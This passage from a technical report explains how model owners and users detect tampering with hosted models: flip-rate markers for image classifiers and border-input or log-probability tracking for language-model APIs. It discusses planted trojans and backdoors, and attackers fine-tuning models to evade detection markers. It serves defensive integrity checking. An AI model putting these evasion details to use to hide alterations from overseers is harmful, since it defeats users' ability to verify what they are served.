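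Bai and colleagues assume that tampering is equally likely to move a decision boundary in any direction, so a marker very close to a boundary between two classes should flip about half the time. Later methods raise this rate by placing markers where several classes meet.

### Results on three digit classifiers

Le Merrer and Trédan first compared the four kinds of input in 2019 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used three types of neural network: fully connected, convolutional (which detects the same small patterns anywhere in the picture) and recurrent (which processes the picture as a sequence). They altered the networks by quantization, setting some of the weights to zero, fine-tuning and watermarking (embedding a hidden signature in the network). Each test used 100 markers of one kind, and they ran it ten times.

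Fewer than 2% of test images changed label. At a rate of 2%, ten queries detect the tampering in 18% of cases, and 99% detection takes 228 queries. On the recurrent network, up to 79% of boundary images changed label when the researchers set weights to zero, and up to 86% did when they added a watermark. At either rate, three queries are enough for 99% detection.

These rates are well above the 50% that Bai and colleagues' assumption would suggest for two classes. Either the alterations tended to move the boundary back past the markers, or more than two classes met near many of them. Both explanations are plausible. The first would fit because the original model had only just begun to mislabel these images, so a slightly different model might well give them the labels of the pictures they came from.

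The 79% and 86% flip rates are also the highest that boundary images reached, and they come from only one of the three networks, so planning for only three queries would be risky. If the flip rate on another network were 20%, three queries would detect the change just under half the time, and detecting it 99% of the time would take 21. The markers also missed some changes, which may be too small for any practical test to detect.

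### Detecting a planted trojan

None of the markers contains a trojan's trigger, so they can reveal the trojan only if planting it also changes the network's answers to other inputs. Le Merrer and Trédan found that planting a trojan in one network changed its labels for random black-and-white images 45.6% of the time. The lower rate they report for that network is 5.2%.

| Flip rate on the trojaned network | Detection with ten queries | Queries for 99% detection |
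|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 41% | 87 |
| 45.6% | 99.8% | 8 |

So inputs that need no access to the weights worked very well here, while boundary images gave the highest rates against weight-zeroing and watermarking on the recurrent network. An owner who doesn't know what kind of tampering to expect might mix the two. With a markers that flip at rate p and b markers that flip at rate q, the formula becomes

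P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^a × (1 − q)^b

If the flip rates are the same as in these experiments, five black-and-white images would detect the trojan 95% of the time, and five boundary images would detect the zeroed weights more than 99.9% of the time. Splitting ten queries this way slightly lowers the chance of detecting the trojan, compared with sending only black-and-white images, but protects against both changes.

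The result for the trojan doesn't extend to every hidden trigger. This one was detectable because planting it also changed many unrelated answers. If an attacker avoided that side effect, these markers would not detect the trigger.

### Five larger models

MNIST pictures are small and easy to classify, so Le Merrer and Trédan also tested five larger image models (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet, MobileNet and DenseNet) using VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. They concluded that tampering could be detected efficiently in these models too. The experiment supports using markers on larger models, but it included only test images and images sensitive to weight noise, so it doesn't show that boundary images would reach the same flip rates there as on the recurrent digit classifier.

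Test images may be more useful on harder tasks. Their flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, which is low for digit classifiers but high for models that often make mistakes. Two ImageNet classifiers that are each 75% accurate could disagree on up to half of the test photographs, but they could also agree on nearly all of them if they make the same mistakes.

An owner with a trusted copy can measure the flip rate directly by quantizing one copy, fine-tuning another, setting some weights to zero in a third, and counting how many markers change label in each. They should base the query budget on the lowest rate among the changes they want to detect, because a budget based on the average would be too small for the changes that are hardest to detect. They should also choose the markers without using these altered copies, or the measured rates will be too high.

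A small trial can still mislead. If none of 100 randomly drawn markers flips, the true flip rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, about 150 queries would detect the change 99% of the time. But the rate could also be zero, and then sending more markers from the same pool would never reveal the change.

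## Can more sensitive inputs reduce the number of queries?

An owner whose markers flip more often needs fewer queries. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of making such markers. The best raised the average flip rate from 7% for ordinary pictures to 49%, which cuts the idealized number of queries for 99% detection from 63 to 7. But the rates varied widely between kinds of tampering, and one method did worse than ordinary pictures on four of the six kinds.

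Most of the methods in this section need the model's weights to make the markers, but all the methods can work with label-only access once the markers exist.

### Maximizing the effect of a weight change

He and colleagues call their markers sensitive samples. Let W stand for the weights and f(W, x) for the probabilities that the model gives each class for a picture x. If someone changes the weights by a small amount ΔW, the probabilities change by roughly

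f(W + ΔW, x) − f(W, x) ≈ (∂f/∂W) × ΔW

The owner doesn't know ΔW in advance, but can calculate the derivative ∂f/∂W, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to each weight. The method adjusts the picture to make this response as large as possible:

maximize ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖² while ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The method maximizes the sum of the squares of all the derivatives while keeping the marker within a small distance ε of an ordinary picture x₀, so that the marker still looks natural.

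Sensitive inputs tend to lie near a decision boundary, as the spam filter shows. Suppose the filter turns its score s into a probability of spam, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The derivative of p with respect to the weight on links is p × (1 − p) × links. This is about 0.000003 for a message with ten links, where p is almost exactly 1, and 0.5 for a message with two links and one exclamation mark, where p is 0.5.

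A message with five exclamation marks and no links also lies on the boundary, and its sensitivity, summed over the two weights, is five times as high (1.56 compared with 0.31). But it doesn't activate the weight on links, so it can't reveal a change to that weight. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* deals with this by making 500 markers and choosing a few for their coverage, much as Luo and colleagues chose test inputs. It measures coverage by counting active neurons (those with a nonzero output) instead of weights. In one face-recognition network, ten markers chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

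### What the 99.95% claim rests on

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* claims a detection rate above 99.95% on all the attacks it tested. The researchers measured this with label-only access, counting a detection only if at least one marker got a different top label. The table gives the share of tests that missed the change.

| Alteration | 1 marker | 2 markers | 3 markers | 8 markers |
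|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in a face-recognition model | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs get any wrong label | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs become "Speed 100km" | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression to a quarter of the size | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

The claim holds with three markers for the first three attacks, but only with eight for compression. Each figure comes from 10,000 repetitions, apparently with new markers each time but the same altered model, since the paper lists a single success rate for each attack. If so, the results show that almost any draw of markers catches these four altered models, but they don't give a detection rate for other trojans or compressed versions.

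Three selected markers together missed the compressed model 4.7% of the time. A single marker misses it 48.9% of the time, so three independent markers would all miss it 11.7% of the time. The selection step probably explains the difference, because markers that activate different neurons are less likely to all miss the same change.

The paper also claims that detection takes up to 103 times fewer queries with markers than with ordinary pictures. That figure is for the attack that makes the model read stop signs as speed limits, with a target of one miss in 100 million tests, which took 3 markers or 309 ordinary pictures. Detecting the same attack 99% of the time took 2 markers or 77 ordinary pictures, a reduction of about 38 times. For compression, the reduction was about 16 times. The compression results are not fully consistent, since eight markers missed 0.04% of changes in one experiment,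 while a longer run needed 18 markers to get below 0.1%.

An attacker who knows the method might try to make the altered model insensitive to it. To test this, the researchers made a separate set of sensitive samples and fine-tuned the altered models on them. This made the tampering easier to detect, because the extra training moved the models further from the original. The share of stop-sign attacks that a single marker missed fell from 12.26% to 4.82%.

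More detailed answers from the model can reduce the number of queries further. When He and colleagues let the tester see the three most probable labels in order, a single marker caught every attack in the table every time. Probabilities helped less reliably. Three markers caught 95% of changes made by compression when the tester saw the top label, but only 88% when they saw the top probability rounded to two decimals. Most of those probabilities rounded to 100% in both the original and the compressed model, so rounding removed the difference.

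He and colleagues also tested changes that did not come from a known attack by adding random noise to 1% of the weights in a single-layer face classifier. Sensitive samples caught more than 95% of these changes. The owner has to make new sensitive samples after every approved update.

### Placing markers where several classes meet

IBSF, the method of Bai and colleagues, aims for a flip rate above the 50% expected at a boundary between two classes by looking for places where more classes meet. Suppose K classes tie for the highest score on some picture and an alteration is equally likely to put any of them first. The original label then survives with probability 1/K, so the flip rate is

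1 − 1/K

This gives 50% for two classes, 67% for three and 90% for ten. The calculation is idealized, but Bai and colleagues also report, from both theory and experiment, that sensitivity increases with the number of classes.

To find such pictures, IBSF adjusts the pixels to maximize

−Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

where the sum runs over the K most probable classes. Each term is largest when p_c is about 0.37. With two classes, both can reach that value, which leaves 26% for the other classes. Three or more classes can't all reach 0.37, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The best they can do is to share all the probability equally, which is a tie. The owner needs the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the sum.

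SDBF, from Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, also looks for ties but prefers steep boundaries, where the scores respond more strongly to a change. It works with the scores y that the model computes before turning them into probabilities, and minimizes

Var(y) − λ × ‖y‖

over the highest-scoring classes. The first term pulls the scores together. The second rewards large scores, and the constant λ sets how much that matters.

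Large scores help because the ties are never exact. Suppose a model with two classes gives one picture scores of 1.00 and 0.95 and another picture scores of 10.00 and 9.95. Both pictures get probabilities of about 51% and 49%, so IBSF would rate them equally. If tampering lowers the top class's score by 1%, the first picture's top score falls to 0.99 and its label stays the same, but the second picture's falls to 9.90 and its label flips. As with IBSF, the owner needs the weights to make the markers.

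*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes fingerprints placed where several classes meet as "extremely vulnerable to model modifications". This is a drawback for that paper's purpose, since an owner trying to recognize a stolen copy of a model needs markers that survive alterations, but a tampering test needs this sensitivity.

### Fragile watermarks

Some researchers call a set of markers and their labels a fragile watermark, because it breaks when the model changes. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, make one without altering the model. They got the idea from training pictures that a network repeatedly learns and forgets, for which the predicted probabilities tend to be spread more evenly over the classes. The method turns ordinary pictures into similar ones by reducing

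D(p) = Σ p_i × (p_i − 1/n)²

where n is the number of classes. D is zero when all classes are equally probable, so the method aims for a tie between all n classes. One photograph started with a confident prediction, was split between four classes after 500 steps, and ended up spread over all ten. (The update rule as printed would increase D, so its plus sign is presumably a misprint.)

Yin and colleagues say that the owner needs only the model's output probabilities to make these markers. But each step uses the derivative of D with respect to every pixel, and calculating that exactly requires the weights. The owner could estimate the derivative from the probabilities by changing one pixel value at a time. For a color picture of 64 by 64 pixels, this would take more than 12,000 queries per step, or about 120 million over the 10,000 steps they ran. They report that those steps took 160 seconds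 on a home graphics card, so they almost certainly used the weights.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned four image classifiers on ordinary training data at a low learning rate, which makes each training step small. At the lowest rate, 50% to 83% of markers changed label, compared with 0.06% to 4.9% of test pictures. They also added random noise to the weights. On the hardest image collection, which had 200 classes, the smallest noise flipped 22% of markers and 1.5% of test pictures, so detecting the change with 99% probability would take 19 markers or 311 test pictures. These are strong results for small changes, but the researchers did not plant a backdoor or compress a model, and *The Fingerprinting Paradox* did not include their method.

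*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) describes a method for detecting boundary movement in either direction. The method places two markers on opposite sides of the boundary and also makes their scores large. The spam filter's messages with scores of 0 and 1 form such a pair. Two independent markers that each flip 50% of the time would detect a change 75% of the time, while an ideal pair detects every change that moves the boundary far enough to cross one of its markers.

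### Generated pictures and altered copies

PublicCheck, a method from 2023, changes pictures through a generative model. As Hoque and colleagues describe it, the model compresses an ordinary picture into a short numerical code and can turn a code back into a picture. PublicCheck changes the code little by little until the classifier labels the decoded picture differently, then keeps pictures near that point as markers. The search uses only the top label, so the owner apparently needs the generative model and the original classifier's answers but not its weights. The results resemble Le Merrer and Trédan's boundary images, but PublicCheck searches through codes instead of pixels.

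MiSentry (2024) adjusts pictures until the original model's outputs on them differ as much as possible from those of altered copies, rather than looking for boundaries. The owner makes these copies, which requires the model's weights. Le Merrer and Trédan's noise method also compares the original with altered copies, but it picks from existing images instead of optimizing new ones. MiSentry's markers may work less well against kinds of tampering that the copies don't include.

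MiSentry also limits how uncertain the original model may be about a marker, so that the marker is harder for a provider to recognize. This makes the markers somewhat less sensitive. In tests on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, Hoque and colleagues measured a flip rate of 26.8% when they allowed the full range of uncertainty found in ordinary pictures. The rate was 24.0% with the method's default limits and 17.6% when they allowed only the middle fifth of the range.

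### A comparison on the same altered models

The original papers tested their methods on different models and different kinds of tampering, so their flip rates aren't directly comparable. Hoque and colleagues tested five methods on the same nine combinations of a network and a picture collection. The networks were ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16, and the collections contained small photographs, German traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. For each combination they made 30 altered models, five of each of six kinds:

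- *Last-layer fine-tuning* continued in very small steps until a test prediction changed or the training reached 5,000 steps.
- *A targeted attack* changed the label of one chosen picture while trying to preserve the others.
- *A backdoor* made the model respond to a checkerboard pattern, at a cost of at most three percentage points of accuracy.
- *Bit flips* changed at most five bits, which the researchers chose to disturb few other predictions.
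- *Quantization* stored the weights in 8, 7, 6, 5 or 4 bits.
- *Pruning* set the smallest 5% to 40% of the weights to zero.

They then sent 500 markers made by each method, and 500 ordinary inputs, to every altered model and compared only the top labels. The table gives the flip rates. Its last row gives the number of queries the formula requires for 99% detection, assuming that every marker flips independently at the average rate and that the provider treats markers like any other input.

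| Alteration | SDBF | IBSF | PublicCheck | MiSentry | Sensitive samples | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 21.4% | 15.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Targeted attack | 19.0% | 13.2% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 0.9% |
| Backdoor | 79.4% | 76.3% | 49.8% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 6.4% |
| Bit flips | 48.0% | 47.2% | 25.7% | 10.0% | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| Quantization | 66.4% | 61.0% | 51.7% | 43.0% | 18.8% | 21.1% |
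| Pruning | 62.0% | 61.4% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 9.7% | 11.6% |
| Average | 49.4% | 45.8% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| Queries for 99% at the average rate | 7 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 34 | 63 |

SDBF had the highest flip rate against every kind of alteration, with IBSF close behind on most of them. This supports placing markers where several classes meet. But even SDBF, which searched for ties between ten classes, stayed below the 90% that an exact ten-way tie would give. One likely reason is that pixel values in an image file are whole numbers, so the optimizer can't remove the last small gap between the scores, and a mild alteration may be too small to overcome it.

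The table's ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks. Hoque and colleagues used the official code for IBSF and adapted existing code for PublicCheck and sensitive samples, but they had to write their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry. They also limited how much every method except PublicCheck could change a picture's pixels.

He et al. designed sensitive samples to respond to changes in the last layer, yet only 0.01% of them flipped when that layer was fine-tuned. They were also worse than ordinary inputs at detecting bit flips, quantization and pruning. Their average was higher only because they did better on the backdoor and the targeted attack.

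This may be because the version that Hoque and colleagues tested maximizes the response of log-probabilities, whereas the published formula uses the model's outputs. In the spam filter, the log-probability of "not spam" responds to the weight on links ten times as strongly for the ten-link message as for the one with two links and an exclamation mark. Optimizing for log-probabilities can therefore produce markers far from any boundary, whose scores change easily but whose labels don't.

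The results also come from different models. In the original paper, a single sensitive sample caught the trojan about 94% of the time, but He and colleagues had chosen that sample for the number of neurons it activated. Their attack retrained selected parts of one face-recognition network. The 31% flip rate for backdoors is an average over 500 markers and 45 altered models. An owner can't assume that either figure will apply to their own classifier.

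### Why the average flip rate misleads

A number of queries based on an average flip rate can be too small when alterations differ, as in the earlier example with rates of 90% and 10%. In the extreme case where half of all alterations flip almost every marker and the other half flip none, about half of the tampering goes undetected, whether the owner sends seven queries or 7,000.

Sensitive samples come close to this in the comparison. Their average flip rate of 13.0% gives a budget of 34 queries. At the rates in the table, 34 queries would catch at least 97% of backdoors, targeted attacks, quantized models and pruned models, but only about 1% of models with flipped bits and 0.3% of models with a fine-tuned last layer. Overall, they would catch about two thirds of the altered models, not 99%. Reaching 99% for last-layer fine-tuning would take about 46,000 queries. That estimate is rough because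 it is based on only two or three changed labels out of 22,500.

SDBF's average is less misleading because no kind of alteration had a flip rate near zero. Its seven queries would catch about 93% of the altered models overall, but only 77% of the targeted attacks. Using 22 queries would raise the detection rate to 99% for every kind of alteration, if all alterations of the same kind flipped the same share of markers.

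The average can also hide how much sensitive markers help. By the formula, 99% detection takes 20 ordinary inputs or 5 SDBF markers for quantized models, only a fourfold saving, but about 1,900 ordinary inputs or 20 SDBF markers for last-layer fine-tuning. Markers save the most queries when the change is subtle and ordinary inputs are least practical.

Even the average depends on the mix of alterations, and Hoque and colleagues gave all six kinds equal weight. The quantization row is more useful to an owner who mainly suspects a host of quantizing the model to save money. An owner worried about a targeted attack needs more queries with most of the methods.

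Each row has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it averages over 45 altered models. The quantization row combines 8-bit versions, which may barely differ from the original, with 4-bit versions, which differ much more. If the mildest alterations flip far fewer markers than the average for their kind, 22 SDBF markers will miss some of them. An owner who tests markers on altered copies should therefore also count how many copies change at least one label, because a real test would miss the rest, however high the average flip rate is.

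## How can a user detect a change without a copy of the model?

A user without a copy of the model can record the service's answers to a set of queries, send the same queries later and test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. This can reveal only changes made after the recording.

The main difficulty is that a model's outputs vary by chance even when the model hasn't changed. If the service returns log-probabilities, the user can cheaply average out this variation. If it doesn't, the user can look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the output. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break such a tie.

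### Early comparisons of commercial services

Researchers first measured this kind of change in services that return labels. In *Did the Model Change?* (2021), Chen, Cai and colleagues tested commercial services for speech recognition, sentiment analysis and facial emotion recognition in spring 2020 and again a year later. They ran three services on each of twelve datasets. In 12 of the 36 combinations, accuracy changed by more than one percentage point, sometimes for the worse. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by seven percentage points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it labeled more recordings of "four" as "five".

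Overall accuracy can stay the same despite such changes, because fewer errors of one kind may offset more errors of another. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the confusion matrix, which gives the share of inputs for each pair of correct and predicted labels. Their algorithm sends more queries where the answers are less predictable. If a service always recognizes dogs but guesses randomly on cats, the algorithm sends a few dog pictures and uses most of its queries on cats. The method used up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling for the same precision. The follow-up dataset *HAPI* (2022) contains about 1.76 million recorded predictions from 2020 to 2022.

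These comparisons need many inputs with known correct labels. They also work best when a service always gives the same answer to the same input, which language models don't do.

### Why one changed reply proves nothing

At ordinary temperatures, a language model picks its words at random, so a different reply is no evidence of a change. Counting how often each reply occurs works, but detecting a small change takes a great many replies. Suppose the log-probability of "yes" falls from −0.31 to −0.33, which lowers its probability from 73.3% to 71.9%. Detecting this with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would take roughly 20,000 replies from before the change and 20,000 from after it.

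The same prompt can get different replies even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. As with image classifiers on different chips, the cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions.

The order changes because servers process requests in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request may share a batch with different requests each time, and the chip splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that even when the calculation is repeatable for a given batch, a user can still get varying results because they can't control which batch their request joins. Fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't help, since these differences don't come from sampling.

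*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by Thinking Machines (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025) says that nearly all language-model services give inconsistent results mainly because server load varies. Varying load also causes inconsistency on servers without GPUs. Using more precise numbers reduces the variation, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that this doesn't guarantee consistent results, because no finite format can represent every number exactly.

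These tiny errors change a token only when the two highest scores are very close. But a long reply has many chances for that to happen, and one different token can alter everything after it. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a reply of 500 tokens would differ 39% of the time.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured the effect in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. In its simplest test, 50 trials produced three or four different outputs, depending on which software component did part of the calculation. With prompts cut from a long text, one setup produced 18 different outputs. In a mode that keeps the order of the additions fixed, all trials in each test produced the same output. A provider can therefore remove this source of variation, but a user can't make it do so.

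### Tracking log-probabilities

Log-probabilities also vary between identical requests, but they fluctuate around an average. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output. They record the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens (5 to 20, depending on the service) and ignore which token the model picks.

To compare two periods, they collect N responses from each. Different responses may list different tokens, so if a token is missing from one response, they give it the lowest log-probability in that response. They then average each token's log-probability over each period and calculate

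S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

where n is the number of tokens, and a_i and b_i are the averages for token i before and after. In the example with "yes" and "no", the log-probability of "yes" falls from −0.31 to −0.33 and that of "no" rises from −1.31 to −1.27, so S is (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.03.

Whether 0.03 is a large difference depends on how much the service normally fluctuates. A permutation test can be used to judge this without assuming that the fluctuations follow a particular distribution. It pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two new groups of N, and recalculates S. This is repeated many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the original. If nothing changed, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so counting any p-value below 5% as a change gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

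### How small a change log-probabilities reveal

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to its weights, in amounts from barely noticeable to severe. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and mixed their queries with simulated traffic to reproduce the effect of batching.

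The table compares the paper's method with two alternatives by area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test of a changed model gives a higher score than a test of an unchanged one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. The costs are for hourly queries at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| What the method compares | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
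| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The method in the last row is model equality testing. The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. The costs are for one reply to each prompt per hour. Each test in the experiment used ten replies per prompt from each version, which would take ten hours to collect at that rate.

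Log-probabilities have a clearer advantage for small changes. They reliably revealed the removal of one weight in 1,024, the mildest pruning in the benchmark. The algebra questions worked only once about one weight in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only once half the weights were removed. Log-probabilities could even reveal a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

All three methods performed poorly on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

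### What the live results can miss

The live study by Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. They compared each day's 24 hourly responses with those of the day before and ignored any S below 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that the log-probabilities moved by 1 on average, and a move of 1 changes a probability by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.03 in the example is less than a thirtieth of that threshold, so the study provides little evidence about how often providers make subtle changes.

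The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected models with published weights. The researchers found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which rules out large shifts in the first token after "x" but not smaller updates.

Looking only at the first token can miss changes that appear only later in a reply. For example, a provider could shorten replies by raising the probability of the token that ends them. Chauvin and colleagues think such changes are rare. The larger limitation is that most services don't return log-probabilities. A service can also refuse requests for very short replies, which makes each query more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

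### Finding border inputs

B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a later method from Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the text that the service returns. The user first looks for border inputs by sending each of many very short prompts, usually a single token, three times at temperature zero. A prompt counts as a border input if its three replies don't all start with the same token.

Three tries won't find every tie. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies begin with the same one 25% of the time, and the search passes over that prompt. Trying each prompt more often would catch more ties but waste requests on prompts that have none. Let f be the share of prompts with a two-way tie. If the user moves on as soon as two replies differ, the expected number of requests per border input is

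4/f − 2/3

with a limit of three tries. With a limit of two it is 4/f, which is always slightly more. A limit of four is better only if over 75% of prompts have a tie. At f = 1%, the costs are 400 requests for two tries, 399 for three and 456 for four, so the choice between two and three hardly matters.

Chauvin and colleagues attribute exact ties between token scores to limited precision and variation between batches. Ties would almost never happen if scores could take any value, but computers round them. For example, many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which can only represent multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so scores of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. Small differences between batches can then decide which token comes first.

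Once the user has a few border inputs, they send each one 50 times and store the first tokens as reference answers. Finding the inputs and recording these answers cost less than half a cent per endpoint in the live study.

### Why a tie makes small changes visible

Suppose the two highest scores differ by d and all other tokens are negligible. At temperature T, the model returns the leading token with probability

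p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Now suppose someone alters the model and the gap changes by a small amount δ. The probability moves by about p(1 − p) × δ/T, which is the signal that the user wants to detect. The noise comes from sampling, and the standard deviation of a single reply is √(p(1 − p)). The squared ratio of signal to noise is therefore

SNR² = p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²

The number of replies needed is proportional to 1/SNR². Lowering the temperature T increases the second factor, because dividing the scores by a smaller number magnifies the change. The effect on the first factor, p(1 − p), depends on whether there is a tie. With a tie, d is zero, so p is 50% and p(1 − p) is 1/4 at any temperature. SNR² then grows without limit as T approaches zero.

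Without a tie, the model chooses the leading token almost every time at low T, both before and after a small change. As T falls, p approaches 100% and p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−d/T), much faster than 1/T² grows, so SNR² falls to zero.

The table shows how many replies a user would need to detect a change of δ = 0.01 with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. These numbers apply if the user knows the exact original probabilities and which token would become more likely.

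| Temperature | Two tokens tied | Scores differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340,000 | 440,000 |
| 0.5 | 86,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.2 | 14,000 | 520,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,400 | 19 million |

At temperature 1, the tie makes little difference to the number of replies needed to detect the change. At 0.1, it reduces that number by a factor of more than 5,000. At still lower temperatures, the change breaks the tie almost completely. At 0.001, for example, it turns a 50/50 split into 99.995% and 0.005%, so a few replies are enough to detect it.

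Chauvin and colleagues prove the result for any number of tokens. If a single token has the highest score, SNR² approaches zero as the temperature does. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, SNR² goes to infinity unless the change shifts all the tied scores by the same amount. They show that almost every direction of change to the weights avoids this exception.

The theorem describes very small changes and exact ties, so it explains why border inputs work but doesn't predict detection rates on real services. Chauvin and colleagues found that at a temperature of exactly zero, many endpoints behave differently from what the theory predicts for temperatures close to zero. They suspect the software treats zero as a special case.

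### Comparing the sets of tokens

Near temperature zero, the model in theory picks equally often among the tokens tied for the highest probability and never returns any other. The user can therefore compare the set of tokens in the reference answers with the set in the new replies. The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if either set contains a token that the other lacks.

Suppose "A" and "B" are tied for some prompt. The 50 reference answers will almost certainly contain both. After the model changes, it returns only "A", so "B" is missing from the new replies and the test raises an alarm. An unchanged model can also return the same token every time by chance. With n new replies, the probability of this is

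2 × (1/2)^n

which is 25% for three replies and 0.2% for ten. Three replies to one prompt are therefore far too few for a reliable test. Three-way ties need even more, because three replies contain all three tokens only 22% of the time.

Using several prompts can fix this, but only if the user combines the results sensibly. With five prompts and three replies to each, an unchanged model would lack a token on at least one prompt 76% of the time, so raising an alarm at the first missing token would make the test useless. The model would lack a token on all five prompts only 0.1% of the time (0.25^5), and on at least four of them 1.6% of the time.

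In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues average a distance over the prompts instead of counting missing tokens. For each prompt, they take the share of replies that begin with each token, and add up the differences between the reference answers and the new replies:

TV = ½ × Σ |reference share − new share|

If the reference answers are half "A" and half "B", three new replies of "A" give a distance of 0.5, while two of "A" and one of "B" give 0.17. For an unchanged model, the average over five such prompts is typically about 0.25. If all five ties break, so that each prompt gets the same answer all three times, the average is 0.5.

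The user could also use the same prompt for all fifteen requests, which would produce a false alarm less than 0.01% of the time. But some changes might barely move the scores for that prompt. In the experiments, five prompts with ten replies each worked better than one prompt with fifty replies.

### Tests on altered models

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, using an extended version of TinyChange. They tried 20,000 short prompts on each model and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. OLMo-2-7B began every reply with the same token, so they used the second token instead.

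With five prompts and three new replies to each, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The next-best method that uses only text, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for the same money. Reaching 0.88 with that method cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT still reached 0.87.

A test with an AUC of 0.90 can catch far fewer than 90% of changes. If the scores of changed and unchanged models followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch 57% of changes at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 30% at a rate of 1%. The real figures will differ, because the AUC averages over changes of very different sizes. With hourly checks, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 440 false alarms a year. A user can repeat the check after an alarm, or wait for several alarms in a row, which improves reliability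 but delays detection.

### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 prompts, the share was 76%, or 78% if they included models that had to produce some reasoning text before answering. Between 66% and 69% of the endpoints had at least five border inputs, the number B3IT normally uses.

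These OpenRouter endpoints were relatively cheap, so the shares may not apply to the most expensive models. An earlier search of a different set found border inputs on only 53 of 93 endpoints, despite trying up to 5,000 prompts on each.

B3IT failed on two endpoints where Amazon's Bedrock service runs OpenAI's gpt-oss models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Bedrock hides it, so the first token the user sees comes after a long text in which chance differences may already have accumulated. If a service shows the reasoning, B3IT can use the first token of the reasoning instead.

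Users can't share one list of border inputs for all models, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another. The overlap is larger between two providers of the same model, with odds about 2.4 times as high, but it is still too small for users to skip searching for each provider's border inputs.

### Eight lasting changes in 23 days

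The researchers then monitored the 53 endpoints from the earlier search for 23 days, collecting three new replies per prompt each day. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If the tied tokens were equally likely, an unchanged model would practically never meet that condition by chance. The rule also excludes brief faults and any change in the first or last few days.

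Eight endpoints met the condition. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Two other changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have done something similar.

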